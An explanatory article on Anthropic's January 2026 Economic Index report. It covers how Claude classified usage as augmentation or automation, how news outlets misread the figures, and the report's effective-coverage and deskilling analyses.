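# Augmentation or Job Replacement: How Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index Was Read

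## What the January 2026 report measured

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people and businesses use Claude, the AI model developed by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic started the series in February 2025 and has published a new report every few months since, with data that outside researchers can download. The reports use the company's own records of what users asked and what Claude answered. Earlier researchers had mostly predicted which jobs AI might affect, or surveyed people about whether they used it. Usage records show actual use directly, though only for one company's product.

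Anthropic (2026) published the fourth report, *Economic primitives*, on 15 January. It covers one week of use in November 2025, and its lead authors were Ruth Appel, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. Much of the news coverage relied on two figures from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. There, 52% of conversations counted as "augmentation", meaning roughly that the user worked with Claude, and 45% as "automation", meaning that the user handed a task over. News outlets took this to show that Claude mostly helps workers and does not replace them, and contrasted it with warnings by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of mass white-collar job loss. How well the figures support that reading depends on what Anthropic counted and how.

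### The sample

Anthropic drew two random samples from 13 to 20 November 2025. The first holds one million Claude.ai conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans. The second holds one million records of traffic sent directly to Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers and firms build Claude into their own software. The company calls the first sample consumer data and the second enterprise data, but notes that each label fits only most of its sample. The plans listed for the first sample do not include Team and Enterprise, the chat accounts that Anthropic sells to organisations, so employees' conversations through those accounts appear in neither sample.

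The two samples also count different things. A Claude.ai conversation counts once, however many turns it has. An API record is a single prompt and its response, because requests reach Anthropic independently and nothing in the data links them. If a firm's software calls Claude twenty times to finish a job, the sample may contain just one of those calls. Neither sample counts people, so a heavy user can contribute many conversations, although Anthropic noted that sampling by user had given much the same results in earlier work.

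According to Anthropic's summary of the report, most of the conversations ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The week ended just before the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and by December 2026 the data were a year old.

### How Claude sorts the conversations

Claude, not Anthropic's staff, read the two million transcripts. The procedure dates from the first paper in the series, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which describes it in the most detail. A tool called Clio prompts Claude with a fixed question about each conversation, collects the answers and reports only the totals. To protect users, the results omit any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts.

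One of the questions is what task the conversation involved. The possible answers come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. Handa and colleagues worked with 19,530 task statements, too many to fit into one prompt, so they first had Claude arrange the list as a tree. Software grouped statements with similar wording into sets of about 40, and Claude proposed broader headings for each set. Repeating the process produced 474 middle-level headings under 12 top-level ones. To classify a conversation, Claude picks the best of the 12 headings, then the best heading beneath it, then the best single task beneath that. When the researchers allowed up to three tasks per conversation instead of one, the results were much the same.

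The index then uses O*NET, which lists the occupations that include each task, to convert task counts into occupation counts. When several occupations share a task, each receives an equal fraction of the conversation. The user's actual job does not affect the count, so someone who plans their own meals with Claude adds to the count for dietitians, and a student with a broken program adds to the count for programmers. In the first paper, Claude first screened out conversations with no possible link to an occupational task. Anthropic (2025) dropped that screen in its second report and from then on removed only conversations that its safety systems had flagged.

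The November sample from Claude.ai contained more than 3,000 distinct tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations, and the most common, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6%.

The augmentation and automation figures come from answers to a separate question about how the user engaged with Claude. In the version Handa and colleagues printed, the instructions describe five types of interaction and tell Claude to choose the one that appears most often in the conversation, and to answer "None" liberally when no type clearly fits.

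Two of the five types count as automation. In a directive conversation, the user delegates a task and takes the result with little back-and-forth, as when someone asks Claude to format technical documentation. In a feedback loop, the exchange can be long, but the user mainly reports what happened. For example, Claude fixes a Python script, the user runs it and pastes in the next error message, and they repeat this until the script works.

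The other three count as augmentation. In task iteration, the user keeps reshaping the result. For example, Claude drafts a marketing strategy, and the user likes the start but wants concrete metrics added. In learning, the user wants to understand something, such as how neural networks work. In validation, the user brings their own work for checking, such as a database query meant to find duplicate customer records.

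Feedback loops and task iteration can both go on for many turns, and they differ only in whether an error message or the user's own judgement drives the next request. Learning fits a little oddly in the augmentation group, since a person who asks how neural networks work may not be working on a task. In the breakdown Anthropic (2025) gave when it launched the Index, task iteration accounted for 31.3% of conversations, learning for 23.3% and validation for 2.8%, so two fifths of the "augmented" conversations were requests for explanation.

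The two group names come from economics, where automation means that a technology substitutes for human labour and augmentation means that the technology complements it. Claude's labels are narrower and describe only how the user and Claude interact in a chat. If a user has Claude write a whole memo and then spends an hour rewriting it elsewhere, the exchange still counts as automation, as Anthropic pointed out at the launch.

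To test Claude's accuracy, Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand for each question. Human raters agreed with Claude's choice of interaction type in 90.7% of cases and found its choice of O*NET task acceptable in 86%. The researchers ran this check once, using early 2025 Claude models and conversations users had submitted as feedback.

### Augmentation and automation during 2025

By November 2025, Anthropic had applied the interaction question to four Claude.ai samples. The table gives the shares stated in the January 2026 report and its summary, along with the model that classified the samples.

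| Data from | Augmented | Automated | Classifying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| March 2025 | 55% | 42% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The rows fall short of 100% because 3.9% of conversations in August and 3.0% in November fitted none of the five types. Unmatched conversations also explain why the first report put augmentation at 57% and automation at 43%, while the fourth gives 56% and 41% for the same data. The unrounded figures in Anthropic's launch announcement, 57.4% and 42.6%, add up to 100%, so they must exclude unmatched conversations. Including about 3% of unmatched conversations in the total lowers these figures to 56% and 41%. (The fourth report's summary gives 55% augmentation for January 2025, which is slightly inconsistent with the 56%.) The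 label "January 2025" is also imprecise, because Handa and colleagues dated the conversations behind these figures to 16–23 December 2024.

The August data, published in Anthropic's September 2025 report, were unusual in that automation, at 49%, exceeded augmentation for the first time. Directive conversations had driven the change, rising from 27% of the total to 39% in about eight months. Anthropic suggested that better models were getting things right on the first attempt, or that users had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. By November the directive share had fallen back to 32%. Anthropic suggested that new product features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have led users to work with Claude more collaboratively. Both explanations are guesses, and Anthropic presented them as such. The data do show that the November shift occurred across most kinds of work and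 came mainly from task iteration, with learning contributing less.

Anthropic used a different model as the classifier each time, as the last column of the table shows. To test how much this mattered for August, it reran those conversations through the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive use had still risen significantly, so the upward movement was real. But automation also fell by only four points between August and November, and Anthropic reported no equivalent rerun for the November sample, saying only that such effects tend to be modest. Augmentation probably did recover somewhat, though the finding that it "overtook" automation is a weak basis for conclusions, because a change of classifier can move the figures by about as much.

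Automation in November was still higher than at the start of the year, and Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was "still toward greater automation", though the August spike had overstated its speed. But in the next sample, from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly further. The trade publication PPC Land put the figure at 53%.

The figures above are for the chat product. In the same November week, about three quarters of API records counted as automated, compared with 77% in August, and 64% were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. Part of the gap between the two products arises because each API record is one prompt and one response, which leaves little room for iteration to show. Most of the rest is to be expected when the "user" is software that sends a request and uses the answer. Correcting errors in software accounted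 for one API record in ten. Office and administrative tasks had grown by three percentage points since August, to 13%, which Anthropic took as a sign that businesses were handing Claude routine back-office work such as email, document processing and scheduling.

The automated share of API traffic has also changed, falling sharply in the February 2026 data. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown to supply a large part of the sampled traffic. Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and each call gets its own label.

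Anthropic sampled a million records each from chat and the API, regardless of how much work passes through either channel. Averaging the two sets of figures therefore wouldn't give a reliable number for Claude as a whole.

### Purpose, and the five new measures

The November report was the first in the series to split Claude.ai use by purpose. Claude classified 46% of conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. It classified 74% of API records as work.

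Less than half of the conversations behind the 52% augmentation figure were about work. Coursework and personal use made up 54% of conversations, so the published shares alone would allow every augmented conversation to fall outside work, or every work conversation to be augmented. Neither extreme is plausible, but the released data do not directly give the share of work conversations that were augmented. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) lists interaction type by task and purpose by task, but not interaction type by purpose. By February 2026, coursework had fallen to 12% of conversations and personal use had risen to 42%. Anthropic attributed these changes partly to winter holidays at schools and universities and partly to an influx of more casual users.

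Purpose is one of the five measures the report is named after. Anthropic calls them "economic primitives", meaning basic descriptions of a conversation, which economists can combine in their own analyses. Anthropic collects the data for them by asking Claude nine questions.

- Task complexity covers how long a person would need for the task alone, how long the person needs with Claude, and whether the conversation contains more than one task.
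- Human and AI skills covers whether the user could have done the task without Claude, and how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompt and the reply.
- Use case is the division into work, coursework and personal use.
- AI autonomy measures, on a scale from 1 to 5, how far the user leaves decisions to Claude.
- Task success records whether Claude completed the task, in Claude's own assessment.

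Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai task would take a person 3.1 hours alone and about 15 minutes with its help. Software development requests averaged 3.3 hours without help, with prompts that required 13.8 years of schooling to understand. Requests about managing everyday life averaged 1.8 hours and a little over nine years of schooling. These are a model's estimates, based on conversations that don't show what users did next. Anthropic compared the new classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts. It claimed only that tasks with higher scores should be longer or harder, not that the hours were accurate measurements.

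Of the five, autonomy is the easiest to confuse with automation, which the Index already tracked. Automation concerns how much the user and model go back and forth, while autonomy concerns how much the model gets to decide. Anthropic's example is the request "Translate this paragraph into French", which is highly automated because the user asks once and takes the answer, but leaves Claude very little to decide. Conversely, a user might go back and forth over a business plan for an hour, which would count as augmentation, while Claude makes most of the important choices.

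Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API customers did, even though API use was far more automated.

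## The reading that Claude helps workers and does not replace them

On the day Anthropic published the report, journalists turned its augmentation figure into a claim about jobs. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* stated this most plainly, reporting that the study found AI was "mostly helping" people at work and not taking their jobs. In a Fortune newsletter the same day, *Worried about AI taking your job?*, Goldman (2026) wrote that the future of jobs was too complicated to describe simply as replacement, and that AI appeared to make highly skilled professionals more productive without taking over their roles. Four days later, in *Will AI replace jobs?*, Min told Euronews readers that AI was for now assisting workers, not eliminating jobs.

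Axios and Min both contrasted the study with Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The contrast made a good story because Anthropic was the source of both. But the study describes one week in November 2025, so it doesn't conflict with Amodei's forecast for the next one to five years.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of the report's lead authors, was more cautious than the articles that quoted him. "The future is uncertain," he told Axios. He told Goldman that "we don't know what's on the horizon" and that he hoped outside researchers would use the data to see it a bit more clearly. He does not claim in either article that AI isn't replacing people.

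The trade press also took up this reading. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026), written for the translation industry, says Claude is used for review, validation and workflow support rather than autonomous execution. But the Index doesn't identify who is using Claude, so it can't show how translators work. UNLEASH's *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026), written for human resources managers, opens with Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" but takes the message to be nearly the opposite, that AI is reshaping roles without replacing professions.

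Other outlets focused on different parts of the same report. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* led on how often Claude fails. The Financial Times led on inequality, with a headline saying that Anthropic "warns" rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen it. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), a blog post, checked that headline against the report and concluded that the report doesn't really support it. The post has a point about the January report, in which Anthropic wrote only that its findings raise the question of whether AI will narrow or widen the gaps between countries. Anthropic had warned about inequality more plainly in its September 2025 report, and Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) quoted that warning.

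*AI Use*, from the German site heise online, disagreed most sharply with the reading that Claude helps workers. It reports that people in Anthropic's data give AI the complex tasks and keep the routine ones, while many bosses assume the opposite.

### The case for the reading

Anthropic's success figures support this reading better than augmentation's small lead over automation does. They suggest that Claude does better when a person stays involved. Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, against 49% of API records, and the gap grew with task length. In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A line fitted to those results crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success declined so slowly that the fitted line reaches 50% only when extended to about 19 hours.

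Anthropic suggested that a conversation breaks a long job into smaller steps, and that each turn gives the user a chance to correct course. If so, the user's guidance is part of why the work succeeds, and an employer who removed the user would get worse results.

The comparison is evidence that human direction helps, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much, because other factors could explain the difference. API customers bring different tasks, and an API record may be a single exchange from the middle of a longer job. On both products, people choose what to give Claude and may avoid tasks they expect it to fail. Claude also graded its own work.

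McCrory told Axios that Claude can produce a broad overview of research in minutes, but that its value depends on the reader's ability to evaluate it. Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which in McCrory's view makes human oversight "that much more valuable". Anthropic drew the same conclusion more tentatively in the report, writing that Claude's difficulties with complex work "could" raise the value of professionals' expertise instead of displacing them. Software requests fit this argument. Claude rated 61% of them successful, compared with 78% of requests about everyday life. It also estimated that users could have completed 82% of the software requests on their own, so most of these users probably knew enough to spot a bad answer.

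This is a reasonable argument, but "struggle" is a strong word for the schooling figures. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that call for less than a high school education and 66% of college-level tasks. By those figures, simple work needs checking almost as often as complex work. Claude also sped up complex work more, by an estimated factor of 12 for college-level tasks and 9 for high-school-level tasks. The savings were still larger for complex work after Anthropic discounted them for failures.

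If complexity keeps people involved, complex tasks should show more augmentation and less automation. Anthropic looked for a relationship between the schooling a prompt required and the automated share, and found essentially none on either product. None of the three articles mentioned this result, which also counts against heise's version. People do bring Claude tasks that require more education than the average task in the economy, but they don't hand those tasks over entirely at a higher rate than simpler ones.

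Claude could help workers and still reduce hiring, as McCrory's own habits illustrate. He told Goldman that he gives Claude increasingly demanding work, which he might have given to a research assistant if he employed one. Claude is clearly helping McCrory, and nobody has lost a job. But if enough economists do the same, fewer of them will hire assistants. Because he delegates these tasks, the Index would probably count many of the exchanges as automation, even though he would describe himself as a worker whom AI helps.

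### The three articles against the report

Anthropic studied transcripts, and its report contains no finding about whether anyone lost or kept a job. This is the largest difference between the report and the coverage. Axios wrote that the study "finds" AI helping people instead of putting them out of work. It based the claim about helping people on a count of conversation types and added the claim about jobs. Min used the softer "suggests", and Goldman claimed the least, at least in the headline. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had "previously lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions", and it added a survey of users to fill part of that gap.

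The 52% figure covers all Claude.ai conversations, fewer than half of which were for work. But Axios reported that 52% "of work, on the Claude site" involved augmented tasks, and Min applied the figure to "work-related conversations".

None of the three articles gave the automated share for the API, which was about three quarters. This omission matters more than the wording because API traffic was the more work-related of the two samples, at 74%, so a reader who wanted to know how businesses use Claude needed the API figure at least as much as the 52%. A careful article would have given both figures with a warning about each, since each API record holds only one exchange. Axios and Min instead described the sample as two million conversations from Claude's free and paid services. A reader would naturally assume that the roughly even split between augmentation and automation applied to all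 two million, but half were API records with a very different split.

All three articles then reported that a large share of jobs "can now use AI" (or are "now able to") for at least a quarter of their tasks. The report's figure, 49%, is the share of occupations in which Claude use had appeared for at least a quarter of the listed tasks across Anthropic's pooled samples. A task that appears in any sample stays in the count, so the figure can rise from one report to the next but can't fall. It doesn't measure how many workers in those occupations use AI, or what AI could do if they tried. The growth from 36% in the first report to 49% in the fourth therefore shows people trying Claude on a wider range of tasks, and part of it comes from collecting more data. After the next sample, in February 2026, Anthropic reported that the figure had barely moved.

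Goldman printed this number as 44%, up from 36% "in the last report". The correct number is 49%, and the 36% dates from the first report. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), the PDF edition of the same text, also gives 49%, so the 44% doesn't come from there. Axios had misdated the 36% too, to three months earlier. It corrected the date in an editor's note, which also changed the augmented share from 53% to 52%. Since two reporters misdated the same figure, the error may have started in briefing material or an early draft, but this is a guess. Axios kept the word "work" in the corrected sentence, which therefore still misdescribes what the percentage measures.

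Min described the rise from 36% to 49% as "a 13 per cent increase". The rise is 13 percentage points, or an increase of more than a third.

Some of the examples don't match the report either. Axios and Goldman both used radiologists as an example of workers whom AI frees from time-consuming tasks, leaving more time for patients, and Axios called those tasks "rote". But Anthropic singled out radiologists because Claude had high success rates on their two main tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing up the results, which Anthropic described as the core knowledge work that dominates their day. Radiologists might still end up with more time for patients, but the report contains no evidence that they have.

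Goldman also relayed McCrory's claim that AI is spreading across the United States faster than any major technology in the past century. In the report, the claim is about how soon Claude use per person might even out between states. Anthropic estimated two to five years, about ten times faster than earlier technologies spread. It based the estimate on a three-month change and warned that it couldn't rule out a much slower pace. With three more months of data, Anthropic lengthened the estimate to five to nine years.

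### The choice of baseline

Whether augmentation was rising or falling in November 2025 depends on the comparison month. Its share was up five percentage points since August, but down three since March and four since January 2025.

The Decoder compared November with August and accurately reported that users had shifted back to collaboration. Axios and Min compared November with January 2025 and reported a decline. Their reassuring openings are a little odd, because the share they took as a sign that AI helps workers had shrunk over the year. They also slightly overstated the decline. Axios started from the first report's 57%, but the January figure was 56% when counted the same way as November's 52%.

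Neither article mentioned August, when automation had led, so their readers couldn't tell that the "slight edge" to augmentation was about three months old, or that Anthropic thought the underlying trend was still toward automation. Anthropic repeated the point in the summary it published with the report, describing "a slow rise in automation's share of tasks" over the longer period.

Four samples are weak evidence of a trend in either direction, and augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again in February 2026. But Anthropic reported in March 2026 that coding was migrating from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API. Work that moves this way becomes more automated but no longer counts in the Claude.ai percentages, so the augmented share there can hold steady or rise even as automation increases overall.

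### The headlines of September 2025

Four months earlier, the same series of reports had received very different coverage. In *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI’s Effects on Job Market*, Landymore wrote for the technology site Futurism that companies were mainly using AI to automate jobs instead of augmenting human labour. In *Anthropic data confirms Gen Z’s worst fears about AI*, Rogelberg (2025) described a "massive threat to entry-level jobs" in Fortune, which would run Goldman's "not that simple" in January. Shibu made a similar claim in Entrepreneur, in *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace Workers*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) had a drier headline, but its first sentence added that the findings increased the risk of AI upending livelihoods.

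The data from Claude.ai had reversed modestly between the two reports, but the September headlines weren't about Claude.ai.

| | September 2025 report | January 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, augmented | 47% | 52% |
| Claude.ai, automated | 49% | 45% |
| API, automated | 77% | about 75% |
| Figure behind most jobs headlines | API, automated | Claude.ai, augmented |

Reporters wrote about the API in September and about the chat product in January. The API figure had hardly changed, so a January story based on it could have had the same headline as in September.

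The September stories by Landymore, Rogelberg and Shibu also contained an error, reporting the 77% as a share of businesses. It was a share of API transcripts, so a few heavy customers could account for much of it. Bloomberg correctly referred to 77% of companies' usage. Not all the September coverage was alarmed. Axios ran a calm story about uneven adoption between countries and US states, and left out the 77%.

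The headlines differed, but the people quoted in September and January said much the same things. In September, Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School told Rogelberg that AI would automate tasks but not entire jobs. In January, Axios said that AI takes over parts of people's jobs and presented this as reassuring. Stanton, however, expected automation to fall disproportionately on entry-level tasks and to lower wages for that work.

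McCrory was consistent too. He told Rogelberg that there were "likely to be some labor market implications", but that the report wasn't meant to predict them. In Claims Journal's longer version of the Bloomberg story, *Anthropic* (2025), he said it wasn't clear whether automation had grown because the models could do more or because people had become more willing to delegate. In the same story, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, declined to say whether the data supported Amodei's forecast. "We don't know," she said. "This data shows something new is happening."

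Anthropic's own presentation probably explains part of the swing. Its September summary listed among the main findings that API customers were significantly more likely than consumers to automate tasks. The September report also connected the 77% to possible job losses, in a passage Shibu quoted about "potentially displacing those workers whose roles are most likely to face automation". In January, Anthropic's summary gave the Claude.ai split but left out the automated share of API traffic. The full report showed that automation still dominated API traffic, but Anthropic attached no comparable warning about displacement to the figure. The omission from the summary may have been innocent, since the API data were new in September and no longer new by January. Still, a reporter working quickly from the summary would have seen the 52% figure for Claude.ai but not the three-quarters figure for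 the API.

### Anthropic's interest in the findings

Axios wrote that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. On this view, warnings about job losses also advertise the product, because a product that could replace half of all junior office staff must be very capable. Landymore had made a similar complaint in September, when he called the job-loss warnings of Amodei and other AI executives "classic Silicon Valley overpromises", though he also thought people should take them seriously.

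One could just as easily suspect the opposite, because a finding that Claude mostly collaborates with people is useful to Anthropic. The company sells to employers whose staff may resist a tool that threatens them, and the governments it operates under could restrict or tax such a tool.

Neither a wish to look revolutionary nor a wish to reassure people explains the January report well. A company trying to look revolutionary wouldn't have cut its own estimate of what AI might add to annual US productivity growth. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. In January it multiplied the time saved on each task by the task's success rate, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on Claude.ai use and 1.0 based on the API. The estimate falls further, to 0.8 and 0.6, if the tasks within a job depend on one another, so that those AI can't speed up hold back the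 rest. And if Anthropic had mainly wanted to reassure people, it wouldn't have written that the trend was toward automation, or that removing the tasks Claude covers would leave many jobs less skilled. Commercial interest is more likely to have affected what Anthropic put in the summary than what it put in the tables.

Anthropic responds to such doubts by saying that anyone can examine the data. "We're committed to open sourcing this data," McCrory told Goldman, and Heck had told Axios that the September release was one way the company lives up to its value of transparency. This response is somewhat persuasive, since outside economists have used the augmentation and automation shares in their own research on employment, and the blogger who objected to the Financial Times headline praised Anthropic for publishing data it was not required to publish.

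Outsiders can download totals, but they can't read the transcripts, draw a different sample or test whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly. The public files are therefore good enough for checking whether a newspaper misquoted Anthropic, but much less useful for finding Anthropic's own mistakes.

By September 2026 Anthropic was considering whether to influence the balance between augmentation and automation as well as measure it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), McCrory told a forum at Harvard that his team wanted to test whether the company could steer its technology toward complementing workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. He presented the project as part of a wider effort to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. Anthropic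 thinks product features such as file creation and memory may have helped raise the augmented share in November 2025. If it tries to raise that share deliberately, outside checks on the labels will matter more, because Anthropic's own model assigns the labels used to measure its success.

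## The reading that AI changes jobs unevenly

Anthropic itself concluded in January that AI's effect on the economy was "unlikely to be uniform", rather than that Claude helps workers or replaces them. In its account, what happens to a given worker depends on how reliably AI handles the job's central tasks, and on whether those tasks are its more or less skilled part. If this is right, two people whose jobs look equally open to AI could fare very differently, and neither could learn much about their own prospects from the 52% augmentation figure.

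### From task coverage to effective coverage

The Index's oldest measure of Claude's reach into a job is task coverage, the share of an occupation's O*NET tasks that appear in Claude use. The share of occupations with at least a quarter of their tasks covered rose from 36% to 49%. In the first report, only about 4% had at least three quarters covered. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the 49% figure had stopped growing in February 2026 because almost every task in that month's sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

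A task can count as covered with as few as 15 conversations in a sample of a million. All covered tasks add equally to the figure, whether Claude usually gets them right or wrong, and whether they take ten minutes a month or fill the day.

In the January report Anthropic tried to correct for both problems with a new measure, effective AI coverage, which it defines as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. The calculation takes each task's share of working time, multiplies it by Claude's success rate on that task, and adds up the results:

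effective coverage = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

A task that never appears in Claude use contributes zero. The success rates are Claude's own assessments of Claude.ai conversations. The hours come from Anthropic's earlier study of productivity, and the frequency of each task comes from O*NET's surveys of workers.

An invented job shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a records clerk works 40 hours a week and has three tasks.

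| Task | Hours a week | Share of time | Claude's success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying paper forms into a database | 30 | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Answering questions by phone | 5 | 12.5% | not seen in use | 0% |
| Checking the paper archive | 5 | 12.5% | not seen in use | 0% |

Claude covers one of the clerk's three tasks, the forms, so task coverage is 33%. But the forms take up most of the week and Claude is good at them, so effective coverage is 60%. If the clerk instead spent 30 hours on the phone and five on the forms, task coverage would still be 33%, but effective coverage would drop to 10%.

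Data entry workers have some of the highest effective coverage of any occupation, even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks. Their largest task is reading source documents and entering the data, which Claude does well. Medical transcriptionists and radiologists also rank higher on this measure for the same reason. Claude can't do the hands-on or administrative parts of a radiologist's job, which keeps task coverage low, but reading images and writing up the findings take most of the time.

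Microbiologists appear less affected than their task coverage suggests, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the one that takes longest, hands-on research with specialised laboratory equipment. In its summary of the report, Anthropic said the same of teachers and software developers.

The radiologist result needs careful reading, because a patient's request that Claude explain a scan could also be counted under a radiologist's main task. If Claude then judges that it answered well, the success rate for interpreting diagnostic images goes up, though no hospital has relied on the answer. The data entry result is easier to believe, since copying figures from a document is much the same task whoever asks for it.

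Most occupations with very high task coverage score lower on the new measure, effective coverage, partly because it discounts tasks by Claude's success rate. That rate averaged 67% on Claude.ai, so an occupation with 90% of its tasks covered would have effective coverage of about 60% if all its tasks took equal time and the covered ones had the average success rate. The lower score alone isn't evidence that such a job is safe. Occupations that score higher despite the discount are more informative.

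### How much difference reliability makes

The average success rates, 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API, understate the gap between the two because API customers brought shorter work. Claude estimated that a person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task.

Anthropic calculated effective coverage from Claude.ai data, where success rates are higher than on the API and a person is usually there to correct mistakes. That makes the measure better suited to estimating how much of a radiologist's day Claude could help with than whether it could replace a data entry clerk, since an employer automating the clerk's work would more likely build software on the API. The scores would probably be lower with API success rates.

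Differences in how reliably Claude does tasks probably explain less of the unevenness between jobs than differences in how much time workers spend on those tasks. On Claude.ai, success rates differed by only four percentage points between the simplest and the college-level tasks, and by 17 points between software and everyday requests. If Claude's success rate at copying forms fell from 80% to 66%, the invented clerk's effective coverage would fall from 60% to just under 50%, whereas changing how the clerk spends the week lowered it to 10%. Success rates on single tasks may vary more than these averages do, but the share of the working week spent on a task can range from none to nearly all.

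Reliability also changes fast. The organisation METR uses a fixed set of software tasks to measure how long a task AI models can complete on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the November conversations, succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the sample week, did so on tasks of about five hours. Opus 4.5 would therefore probably finish a four-hour software task that Sonnet 4.5 would probably fail.

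Anthropic's success rates may not show such improvements. METR assigns the tasks in its tests, but Claude's users choose their own, and Anthropic pointed out that they may give a better model harder versions of the same work. The success rate for "modifying software to correct errors" could then stay at 60% while Claude took over much more of a programmer's job. So effective coverage is better for comparing occupations at one point in time than for tracking one occupation over several years.

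### The deskilling exercise

Effective coverage measures how much of a job Claude could do. Anthropic also wanted to know whether Claude was taking the more skilled or the less skilled part. O*NET doesn't give a skill level for each task, so Anthropic estimated one. It turned each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. It then fitted a regression that uses those numbers to predict the schooling typical of the occupation, and used the predicted years of schooling for each task as its skill level.

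The model predicts similar years of schooling for tasks with similar descriptions, whoever performs them. For example, legal secretaries typically have 12 years of schooling, but one of their tasks is to search publications and databases for laws and rulings relevant to a case. The model predicts 17.7 years for this task because it resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

Anthropic estimated that the average task in the US economy, weighted by employment, requires 13.2 years of schooling, compared with 14.4 years for tasks that appear in Claude use, about the level of a two-year college degree. It then removed the tasks Claude covers from each occupation and recalculated the average. Because Claude tends to cover the tasks that need more schooling, the average fell in most occupations, which Anthropic called deskilling, though it rose in a few.

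| Occupation | Examples of tasks removed | Examples of tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7 years); reviewing published material and recommending changes (16.4) | Drawing sketches to illustrate material (13.6); observing production and experiments (13.5) |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5); working out the cost of a trip (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0); collecting payment (11.5) |
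| Property managers | Keeping sales records (12.8); checking rents against the market (12.6) | Securing loans; negotiating with architecture firms; meeting with boards |

The changes described as "deskilling" vary widely in size. The tasks removed from the technical writer's job need three to five more years of schooling than the ones that remain. For the travel agent, the difference is between one and two years, around the level of a high school education.

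Teachers also count as deskilled in this exercise, which removes grading, advising students, research and writing grant applications, and leaves lecturing in person and managing a classroom. Many teachers would disagree, because they consider managing a classroom the hardest part of the job.

Anthropic's deskilling analysis ignores success rates. If a task appears in Claude use, Anthropic removes all of it from the job, even if Claude fails at it a third of the time. The deskilling results therefore reflect only which tasks Claude takes over, while the uneven reading also rests on how well Claude does them. The press sometimes confused deskilling with effective coverage. Goldman listed data entry workers among those facing deskilling, but Anthropic used them as an example of high effective coverage, which doesn't measure how skilled the rest of the job is.

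### Why deskilling could mean lower pay and more jobs

Anthropic modelled its exercise on the work of two MIT economists, David Autor and Neil Thompson. They argue that an occupation's pay and its number of jobs usually move in opposite directions, whereas most people would expect a deskilled occupation to lose both.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from two assumptions. The first is that expertise, meaning the ability to perform particular tasks, has levels, and a worker can do any task at or below their own level but none above it. The second is that everyone in an occupation must perform all of its tasks that machines don't, so nobody can enter without being able to do the hardest of them.

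If a machine takes over the hardest task in an occupation, people who couldn't do that task now qualify, and some of them enter. Employment rises, and the extra competition lowers the pay of those already there. If the machine takes over the easy tasks instead, workers spend their time on the difficult ones and produce more, but fewer people can do the job. Pay rises and employment falls. These changes in pay and employment are relative to the average occupation.

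The standard example is accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose work computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that needed judgement. Their numbers in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average real pay rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost the expert part of their work, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

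Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they put the effect at 18% higher wages for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's expertise requirements. They concede that the accounting clerks' case could have another explanation, that each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The theory rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly as its price falls.

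Anthropic wrote that if years of schooling can stand in for expertise, the theory implies that wages might fall and employment might rise for technical writers and travel agents, while property managers would become fewer and better paid. "Deskilling" in this sense would therefore mean more employment, not layoffs. In a footnote, Anthropic also cited historical evidence against this employment prediction. Employment and wages have both fallen in occupations after technologies that automate their tasks appeared in patents.

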